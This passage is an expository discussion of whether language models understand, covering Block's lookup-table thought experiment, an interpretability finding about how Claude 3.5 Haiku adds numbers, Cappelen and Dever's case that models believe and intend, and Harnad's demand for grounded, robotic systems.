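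Language models are also too small to be Block's machine. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, but a judge with a vocabulary of 10,000 words could open with a trillion different three-word sequences. The model couldn't store a reply to each one even if every weight held a complete reply. Models do memorise some things. Claude 3.5 Haiku has something like a table for the last digits of sums, but it covers only 100 pairs of digits, and the model combines the result with an estimate of the total. A complete table for pairs of two-digit numbers would need 8,100 entries. Reusing a small table in many different sums is a modest example of the general processing that Block's machine lacks. Evidence that a model used separate tricks for each kind of question would count against its having such general processing.

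In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a much stronger conclusion, that advanced language models understand, believe and intend. They start from the models' observable behaviour, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and reject the objection that a model is "just" a device for predicting words. They treat behaviour as evidence of belief rather than as its definition, so Block's machine does not refute them, and they can agree that finding a lookup table inside a model would undermine their case. Finding that a model adds in an unfamiliar way would not undermine it, unless we had reason to think that beliefs about sums depend on adding as people do.

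Harnad would require more than text. In 2001 he pointed out that a computer limited to written symbols could not discuss a photograph or a blue object that a pen pal enclosed with a letter. Many current models accept photographs, but he wanted a system that can also find and handle the things it talks about. A robot that did this using a language model would meet his standard, even if its response times followed a different curve from ours. To explain human thinking with that robot, researchers would first have to find out how its language model works and then compare that with how people think.
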